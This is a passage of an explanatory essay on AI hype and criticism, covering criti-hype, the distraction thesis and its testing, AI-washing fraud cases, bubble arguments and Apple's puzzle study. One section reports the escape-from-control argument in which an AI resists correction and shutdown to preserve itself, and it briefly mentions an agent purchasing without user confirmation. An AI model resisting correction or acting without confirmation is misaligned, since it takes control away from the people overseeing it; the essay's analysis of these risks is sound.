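Merchant's argument resembles an older one with a different target, the critics of technology. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its sellers claim, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds" the hype around a technology. A critic who believes an inflated sales claim and presents it as a danger spreads the claim for free.

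Merchant's column has an example, though he doesn't use the word. Senator Chris Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" advanced chemistry and then offered its knowledge to anyone who asked. "Something is coming", he added. "We aren't ready." Murphy was calling for vigilance, but he had credited a chatbot with a decision. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* explains how such warnings harm regulation, borrowing a distinction between "wishful worries" and "actual agonies" from the historian David Brock. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated emotion recognition as a tool for manipulating whole populations. Campaigners had to bring the discussion back to the harm such software was already doing.

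In his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023), Merchant accused AI companies of using fear to sell their products. Altman had said he was "a little bit scared" of his technology, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had said that it would one day be quite easy to cause great harm with such models. Merchant thought executives kept saying such things partly because a frightening service makes people curious to try it. The more important reason, he argued, is that the real money lies in contracts with large companies, and managers buy automation out of fear that competitors will get it first. He cited the historian David Noble's studies of factory automation in the 1970s and 1980s, which found much the same. An executive who believes that AI is about to upend the economy therefore has a reason to buy it, whether or not it works.

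The idea spread quickly. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* shortened it to "the paranoia is the marketing". A Vice podcast applied Vinsel's word to predictions that AI will kill everyone, and its presenter admitted that Vice's own technology desk was often fond of that kind of doom. Merchant was less certain than the people who repeated him. He told Justin Hendrix in the interview *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (2023) that he didn't know how conscious the strategy was. Hendrix put the opposite case to him, that OpenAI had published papers on misinformation and job losses without waiting for a subpoena, as people had wanted social media companies to do for two decades. Merchant gave OpenAI some credit, but asked why the most apocalyptic claims had arrived just when there was most money to make.

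### Whether the companies warn for gain

Written out in steps, the popular form of the charge is this:

1. AI companies gain when their products seem powerful.
2. Warnings of catastrophe make the products seem powerful.
3. So the companies issue the warnings for gain.
4. So the warnings are false.

Merchant doesn't quite take the last step, though he told Hendrix he was "intensely skeptical" that the technology was as powerful as its makers claimed.

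Companies obviously gain from seeming powerful, at least if buyers think the power will do their work for them. It is less obvious that they gain from talk of extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at investment, since the charge predicts that fear attracts it. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings caused the rise. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT appeared, and brought in both the investors and the worriers. (One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so they aren't disinterested either.)

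Warnings can change what people believe AI could do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading a few headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is still some way from persuading a manager to buy an AI product. Merchant also counted the pause letter among the doomsaying that OpenAI wanted, even though its signatories were asking OpenAI to stop work on its next model. If a demand to halt the product counts as advertising for it, it's hard to imagine a warning that would count against the theory that warnings are advertising.

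The usual reply to the claim that companies warn for gain is that the worry is older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might soon far surpass ours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. The accusation isn't new either. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, describe critics who said that Musk's earlier warnings were a way to raise sales or win a technical race. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that commercial competition makes the race hard to leave, and that someone stuck in it may still have good reason to voice concern. This history shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, though they could still have adopted it because it was useful.

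Many signatories had nothing to sell. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the cryptography pioneer Martin Hellman all signed the May statement. Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely. But of the first 50 names on the center's page, 21 are listed with a post at a technology company. DAIR's reply to the pause letter described academics in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", which would widen the conflict of interest, but the reply gave no figures.

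The charge that warnings are advertising does not fit Meta well. Meta had as much to gain as its rivals from seeming powerful, but it played down the danger. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, complained about "speculative" predictions, and LeCun ridiculed them. So a company with AI to promote may find it convenient either to frighten people or to reassure them.

The best evidence for the charge is that the leaders of the big laboratories didn't sign the March letter, which asked for a halt to their own work, but did sign the May statement, which committed them to nothing. Merchant had already pointed out that Altman professed to fear the technology yet let Microsoft put it into a search engine open to everyone. If you were really worried, he wrote, "you don't open the floodgates". Altman answered that early release lets the company make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly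 low". A sincere executive might also think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone more careless. That dilemma is real, but an insincere executive would cite it too.

More concrete evidence came in June 2023, when Perrigo (2023) reported from documents, in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, that OpenAI had worked to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. According to the TIME magazine report, the company repeatedly argued to European officials in 2022 that they should not treat its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, as "high risk", a label that brings legal duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight.

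Merchant's theory predicts that a company will describe its product as frightening in television interviews and harmless in meetings with regulators. There could be an innocent explanation, since someone can consistently believe that GPT-3 was fairly safe and that a much stronger successor might not be. But the label wouldn't have banned anything, and a company that thinks its systems will become dangerous could be expected to welcome some practice at oversight. The documents make it reasonable to distrust OpenAI's public calls for regulation, but they don't establish what its leaders believed about extinction.

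### Why a motive is not a refutation

Even if every executive who signed the statement did so to raise money, it would not follow that the warning is false. A roofer profits from telling you that your roof leaks, but sometimes it does leak, so you get a second opinion or go up and look.

Probability theory shows how much a motive should count. Write *D* for "the danger is real" and *W* for "the company warns of it". Bayes' rule, which gives the way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, can be written as:

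*P*(*D* | *W*) / *P*(not *D* | *W*) = [*P*(*W* | *D*) / *P*(*W* | not *D*)] × [*P*(*D*) / *P*(not *D*)]

The last bracket holds the odds we gave the danger before hearing the warning. The bracket before it compares how likely the company was to warn if the danger is real with how likely it was to warn if there is none. If the company would warn either way because fear sells, the two likelihoods are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. So if the marketing charge is entirely right, we should ignore what Altman says about extinction, but the charge gives us no reason to think extinction less likely than we did before he spoke.

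The same rule applies to people who profit when the public isn't worried about AI, such as the investor Marc Andreessen. If a financial motive made a claim false, Altman's claim that the fear of AI is justified and Andreessen's claim that it isn't would both be false, which is impossible.

A sceptic has to refute the argument for the danger. Swoboda and colleagues set out its best-known version, in which an AI system escapes human control. It's hard to specify what we want, as King Midas discovered when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. So when people notice that the goal is wrong and try to correct it, the system may resist. If it has become far more intelligent than they are, perhaps by improving itself as Good imagined,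 they may be unable to stop it.

Each of these steps has serious opponents. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (no relation to the Mitchell of the parrots paper), doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Schneier and Sanders (2023) quote in *AI Risks*, expects dangers of this kind to develop slowly enough for us to notice them and change course. Both objections are to the argument itself, and their strength doesn't depend on whether anyone profits from AI.

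People could also cause a disaster by misusing AI, and again the evidence doesn't depend on executives' word. Swoboda and colleagues cite Urbina and colleagues (2022), who used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. That result is worrying even to someone who doesn't believe AI will rebel, and it did nothing to help sell chatbots.

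### The distraction thesis

Critics also argue that, whatever the motives behind the warnings, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation. This is known as the distraction thesis. In June 2023 *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Gebru made much the same argument, as did Clegg, though some of those present harms involved his own employer.

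Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. Such talk is supposed to raise hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the debate, turn discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist yet. The authors object that many academics, politicians and campaigners signed the May statement beside the executives. They also argue that more money for AI could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. This is possible, but it doesn't show that the money was spent that way.

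Even if talk of extinction were proven to distract people from other dangers, that would be bad only if extinction deserved less attention than those dangers. Whether people see the shift in attention as wasted effort or an overdue correction will depend on how likely they think extinction is. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which we should start to take it seriously. The distraction thesis therefore can't replace an argument about how large each danger is. It is also a claim about cause and effect, but for two years hardly anyone on either side tried to measure that effect.

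### What Hoes and Gilardi measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, on 1 February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, included 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

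They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

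Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this "capability" question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

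If the distraction thesis is right, people who have read about extinction will care less about immediate harms than people who have read nothing. The table shows the average difference between these two groups. By convention, a *p*-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four values below 0.05 on average, even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their *p*-values to allow for this.

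| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
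| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible. Ratings of immediate harms were also higher in nearly every comparison, which counts against the thesis, although only the difference in the first experiment is statistically solid. In the third experiment, all the groups still rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe and more within AI's capability, and rated the impact of the two about equally.

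One result does fit the thesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted *p*-value missed the conventional threshold by 0.001. Such an effect is plausible, since a biased hiring program may look minor next to the end of humanity. But it did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger and asked everyone to rate every statement, so the dip was quite possibly chance. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on immediate harms "mixed" and conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The paper's title is bolder, but Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

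The design has limits. Reading five headlines once, in a survey, is a weak substitute for months of front-page coverage. The control group read nothing about AI, so some of the upward drift may come from reading anything alarming about the subject. Most importantly, participants could give both dangers a nine, while newspaper editors and parliamentary committees have to divide limited space and time between them. The researchers also collected rankings, which force a choice, but their published case rests on the separate ratings.

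### Lawmakers, money and the news

These experiments measure individual opinion, which is only part of the critics' concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the thesis but leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

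The evidence on lawmakers is mixed. Alex Hanna and Bender complained in Scientific American that AI companies, in their voluntary promises to President Biden in the summer of 2023, hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling the present harms. That may have been true, but campaigners against biased software would have struggled to get a place at the summit.

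However, the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, with its duties for high-risk uses intact. Biden's executive order on AI, in October, covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as more exotic dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems. At least some lawmakers, then, took the warning about distraction seriously. We can't tell from this what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

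Money is easier to trace, though the sums are small. In August 2023, after the spring's headlines, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in its previous grant, in 2021. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, received $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These figures do not suggest that funding dried up. But foundations plan their grants months ahead, and interest in AI was rising so fast that these groups might have received even more without the competition.

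Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarmist coverage often echoed the extinction theme. This finding doesn't show whether those stories took news space from stories about bias or from unrelated news. Publicity also doesn't guarantee public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

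The clearest change of mind came from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, critic of AI hype and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*. Responding to the Zurich experiments, he wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and had thought so for more than a year. He thought the fear of distraction had proved unfounded both for individuals' opinions and for rival advocacy groups' influence on policy. Since the executive order, he wrote, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

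The rivals' demands had overlapped from the start. Both the pause letter and the reply from the parrots authors called for ways to tell synthetic media from real, and for holding developers responsible for harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), also cited in the letter's footnotes, argued that the social and political damage AI already does can make other threats to humanity worse. On that view, the two groups' concerns are connected, so even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to repair the damage now.

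## Fake AI products and the claim that AI as a whole is a con

Some companies have sold AI that they didn't have. Lawyers call this AI washing, after "greenwashing", and also use the term for exaggerated claims about real AI. These cases affect the wider debate because people who read that a supposed AI product was really run by call centre workers will wonder whether the next one is fake too. But some of the best-known stories are partly false.

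### People doing the machine's work

Nate was a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, said its AI could buy goods from any online shop with a single tap. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. The office alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. Saniger had bought some AI and hired data scientists to improve it, but prosecutors put the app's true automation rate at "effectively zero percent". He raised more than $40 million from investors and allegedly told them that people stepped in only for "edge cases". He also allegedly kept the real figures from most of his staff by calling them a trade secret.

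Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites earlier reporting that people handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions in 2021. The lower figure conflicts with an automation rate of zero, though simple scripts may account for some of the difference, since prosecutors say Saniger had engineers write them for that year's holiday rush. These are all allegations, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

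Amazon's Just Walk Out shops are a less clear case. Customers take what they want and leave, and cameras and sensors work out the bill. In May 2023 the technology publication The Information revealed that over a thousand workers in India had been supporting the system in mid-2022. Their work included labelling video to train it and checking some of the bills. The news drew little attention until it went viral nearly a year later, by which time many people believed that workers in India were watching shoppers and ringing up the goods. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* complained that online pundits were now attacking what they had spent months promoting.

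Rimjhim Singh, in Business Standard, repeated a claim that workers had verified 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales in 2022. Amazon disputed the size of the workforce but acknowledged that staff labelled footage and validated some transactions. According to *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, the company called reports that the system relied on people watching from afar "erroneous". If the 700 figure is right, it measures how often staff checked a bill, not how often the cameras got it wrong. Still, a shop that needs that much checking is far less automatic than an Amazon executive suggested by comparing it to "magic".

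Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold apps built with the help of an AI called Natasha and went bankrupt in mid-2025. The claim in headlines around the world that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India was mostly false. The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* that, according to former employees, about 15 engineers had built a working code generator. It planned a task in steps, wrote tests, had OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude write the code, and submitted the result only if it passed the tests.

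Builder.ai also sold the services of 500 to 1,000 outsourced programmers, in countries from Vietnam to Romania, who built apps for clients. The figure of 700 in the viral claim probably came from them. The *Financial Times* traced the claim to a post by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers passed it on, and publications copied it, including The Pragmatic Engineer itself.

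Former employees have careers to protect, so their word alone wouldn't settle the matter. But the viral version is also implausible. Customers would have noticed a chatbot that took half an hour to answer, and by 2024 anyone hired to impersonate a code-writing AI would have used one. (An older accusation had more behind it. In 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that people were doing much of the work it credited to AI.)

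Builder.ai's accounts brought it down, and if there was fraud at the company, it was conventional financial fraud. The company cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and lenders seized its remaining cash. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) describes an American criminal investigation into its financial reporting. Crosby (2026) reports in *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* that Indian investigators accuse the founder of benefiting from money siphoned out of an electronics manufacturer.

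### Moltbook and the bots that people prompted

People questioned who was steering the AI on Moltbook, not whether AI was involved. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened the site in January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post and people could watch. Within days people were sharing screenshots of agents that had founded a religion or discussed how to talk in private. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database. It listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, and the site had no way to check whether a post came from an AI or from a person with a short script.

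In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) looked for signs of human influence in the timing of posts on Moltbook. The software that ran many of the agents woke them at regular intervals to check the site, so an agent left alone posted at fairly even gaps. An owner who stepped in with a prompt disturbed this rhythm. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their average, which gives a low number for steady posters and a high one for erratic posters. Li could trace none of six viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with erratic accounts, one with an account of mixed pattern, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify.

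Erratic posting times suggest that a person intervened, but not what the person asked for. One owner may have dictated a creed, while another may only have told the agent to be interesting. Moltbook was poor evidence that machines were forming a society, but it wasn't evidence that agents are fake, since the same software could run programs and send messages on its owner's computer.

### American action against AI washing

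Two federal agencies handle most American cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 for false or misleading statements about their use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what companies tell customers, and that September it announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply.

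Counts of the cases that followed differ. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 between 2024 and May 2026, while Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The two law firms probably define the category differently. Neither count is much use for estimating what share of AI products is fake, because agencies choose which cases to bring.

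The thirteenth case on DLA Piper's list concerned "Active Listening", a service that Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold to local businesses. The firms claimed that AI picked out useful conversations overheard by smart devices and aimed advertisements at the speakers. The FTC alleges that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists at a steep markup. They agreed to pay $930,000. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026), the agency added that the service would have been illegal even if it had worked. A privacy campaigner who believed the firms' claims would have engaged in criti-hype by warning the public about listening that, according to the FTC, never happened.

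Under the Trump administration, the FTC has eased some of its AI enforcement but still pursues deception. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the agency to review investigations and past orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation", as Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence and Enforcement* explains. In December the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. It had originally accused Rytr of supplying others with the means to deceive, but now thought this theory too broad. It used a narrower version in the Active Listening case, against the firms that had supplied Cox with misleading sales material. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the Senate in April 2026 that such cases help the AI market grow by removing cheats.

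Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) found no SEC action focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September. Two involved supposed trading schemes. One advertised AI signals as 98% accurate when no trading was taking place, and the other offered trading bots that didn't exist. The third case was against GenesisAI, a start-up that allegedly invented a waiting list of customers for its marketplace of AI models.

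Private investors filed more AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Your AI Disclosure Clean*. Some cases involve ordinary fraud at companies that happen to sell AI. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes one such criminal case, unsealed in April, as conventional accounting and securities fraud.

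### From a fake product to a kind that doesn't work

People who cite these cases often slide between four claims, each stronger than the last:

- This product is fake.
- This kind of product doesn't work.
- AI investment is a bubble.
- AI as such is a con.

If prosecutors are right about Nate, Saniger's app couldn't shop, but that doesn't show that no software can. OpenAI's agent Operator has since made a purchase, though it failed to wait for the user's confirmation, as Rabanser and colleagues noted. A fake doesn't prove that a genuine version exists, either. Swindlers sold perpetual-motion machines for centuries, and none of the machines worked. Finding out whether a kind of product works requires testing that kind of product.

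Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, make such a case in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They use the title phrase for AI that doesn't and can't work as advertised. They mainly criticize predictive AI, by which they mean software that forecasts a particular person's future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or an applicant will do well in a job. Courts, employers and welfare offices buy it to make decisions about people.

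One of their main pieces of evidence is a contest that sociologists ran with data on several thousand American families. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict outcomes at fifteen, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. Much of what determines how a person's life goes is either missing from the records or hasn't happened yet, and more computing power can't supply that information.

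A prediction can also be accurate and still be a bad guide to action. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The prediction was accurate because doctors sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have first sent home the patients in most danger.

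The companies in these examples may sincerely believe that their products work. Calling a product a con therefore requires evidence of deceit, not only of failure, and catching frauds won't remove all the bad products. The failure of predictive products also doesn't discredit other kinds of AI. The difficulty of predicting an eviction, for example, doesn't show whether an LLM can write a working program. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI, which produces text and images, is immature and often oversold but useful to many people.

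### Whether the money is a bubble

A bubble forms when people pay far more for an asset than its future earnings can justify, usually because they expect to resell it for more. The failures described in *AI Snake Oil* would show that there is a bubble only if investors had put most of their money into predictive AI, but the largest sums now go into data centres that train and run generative models.

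Investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that works. In 1846, at the height of Britain's railway mania, Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line. Promoters never built about a third of the railways authorised in those years, and many shareholders lost heavily, but trains ran on the lines that were built. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell by nearly 80% between March 2000 and October 2002. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, but that did not mean online shopping was a con.

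AI companies' revenue in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody wants their products. Axios, citing unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), reported that OpenAI was taking in money at a rate of nearly $70 billion a year by late September, compared with a little over $20 billion for 2025. Reuters, citing one source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), put Anthropic's rate above $65 billion at the end of July. Both figures are projections from recent sales, not audited revenue or profit.

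The spending is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). If what they buy lasts five years on average, one year's purchases cost about $145 billion a year in wear, not counting electricity or staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $135 billion. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also earn money from AI themselves and some of the spending has other purposes. The data centres could pay for themselves if AI revenue keeps multiplying as it did in 2026, but many won't if it levels off soon.

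OpenAI's valuation depends on a lot of that growth. In September it was seeking funding at about 20 times its reported annual revenue, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), a Reuters article citing Bloomberg. Its customers' results are less impressive. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Slow returns are normal for a new technology, as the productivity paradox showed, but lenders may not wait for them.

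Some of the revenue may also be less independent than it looks. In a circular deal, a chipmaker invests in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker can then report a sale that it partly paid for. David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, said on 30 October that the agency was monitoring AI companies' disclosures, as investors worried about such deals. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) expects future cases to concern companies that do build AI but mislead investors about the financing. Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $96 billion, most of it from data centres, can't count as separate evidence against a bubble, because much of it is the same AI spending recorded by the seller.

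So the sales are large enough to show that investors are buying something real, but so far they don't cover the cost of what the companies are building. A crash is possible and might leave less behind than the railway mania did, since AI chips go out of date much faster than embankments and tunnels. But people could still use the models that already existed, and the surviving companies could buy computers cheaply.

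The field has survived lost confidence before. Bender's encyclopedia entry describes the "AI winters" that followed earlier overpromising. American and British funders cut back after critical reports in 1966 and 1973, and during such periods researchers kept working on practical problems such as speech and text processing, often without calling it AI. The American report was about machine translation, which is now in everyday use.

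### What Bender and Hanna mean by a con

*The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, makes the most general of the four claims. Bender and Hanna say that "AI" is a marketing term for a set of different technologies, and that those who sell it do so at other people's expense. In their account, companies take writers' and artists' work to train their systems and hide the low-paid labour the systems rely on. Employers use the promise of automation to cut jobs or make them worse, and public services offer a chatbot to people who need a nurse or a lawyer. Bender and Hanna also make the stochastic-parrot argument, that the text these systems produce has no meaning behind it.

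Bender and Hanna treat enthusiasts and people who fear extinction from AI as two versions of one sales pitch, because both describe AI as a single, powerful and inevitable thing. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, a reply to people who call such criticism a refusal to face facts, Bender (2026) says they wrote their book to reject that picture and turn attention to the harms of making and using these systems. She also objects to a summary that has critics saying AI is "all scam" and will go away. She and Hanna want rules on data and labour that bring the companies "to heel".

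The complaint about the word "AI" is strong. Software that claims to spot criminals from photographs can benefit from the reputation of software that predicts the shapes of proteins, because both are called AI. Bender adds that a dataset can make a hopeless task look legitimate. Once somebody has labelled a set of faces "criminal" and "not criminal", a program can beat chance at reproducing the labels, and people mistake this for proof that criminality shows in a face.

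But if the word "AI" covers unlike things, "AI works" and "AI is a con" are both too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor begin from almost the same complaint. They imagine a world where people have only the word "vehicle" for everything from bicycles to spacecraft, and argue fruitlessly about whether vehicles are good for the environment. These people could make progress by asking which vehicle somebody means. The same question is needed for AI, and some kinds of AI do work well.

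Bender and Hanna can answer that the con is in how companies sell AI, whatever any particular program can do. This is the fairer reading of their book, and much of the evidence supports it, including Nate, Active Listening and the harms to workers. But a claim about how companies use the idea of AI is compatible with some of their systems being extremely capable, so it doesn't give readers grounds to conclude that LLMs can't do much.

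High sales don't refute the claim that AI as a whole is a con, since products that don't work, such as homeopathic remedies, can also sell well. Good performance on tasks would count against it, if the testers were people who would be glad to see the system fail. The business professor Ethan Mollick has asked critics to run such tests by trying as hard as they can to make AI work before they dismiss it. Bender declines, saying it isn't her job to test the companies' products for them. She is entitled to choose her subject, but anyone who wants to know what the systems can do will have to learn it from people who have tested them.

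Most of what Bender and Hanna demand doesn't depend on whether AI as a whole is a con. If a company trains an image generator on an illustrator's drawings without asking, the illustrator has the same complaint whether the generated pictures are good or bad, and more to lose if they are good.

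## The claim in 2025 that AI had stopped improving

In the summer of 2025, many people who had never thought AI was a con decided that it had stopped getting better. Three events persuaded them. In June, researchers at Apple published a study in which leading models failed at well-known puzzles once the puzzles grew long enough. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which disappointed many of its users. Later that month, newspapers spread a finding from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that 95% of companies' AI pilots had shown no measurable return. Only the launch let people compare a new model with older ones. Apple's researchers tested models at one moment, and the MIT group asked about profits, so neither study could show whether AI was still improving.

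### Apple's puzzles

The Apple researchers, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), distrusted ordinary mathematics tests because the questions may have been in the models' training data. For *The Illusion of Thinking* they used four puzzles they could lengthen without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of discs on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

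To free the largest of *n* discs, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 to the middle peg. The player then moves the largest disc once and moves the other *n* − 1 again to put them on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 in total. Three discs need 7 moves, 10 need 1,023, and 15 need 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared "reasoning" models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. They ran 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, allowed up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text), and had a simulator check every move. The ordinary models did as well or better on short puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero beyond a certain length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, solved the puzzle with five discs almost every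 time but hardly ever with eight.

Two of the findings are harder to dismiss than the failures themselves. As the puzzles neared the length at which a model failed, it wrote less reasoning, although it had room for more. When the researchers put the method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, the model still failed at about the same point.

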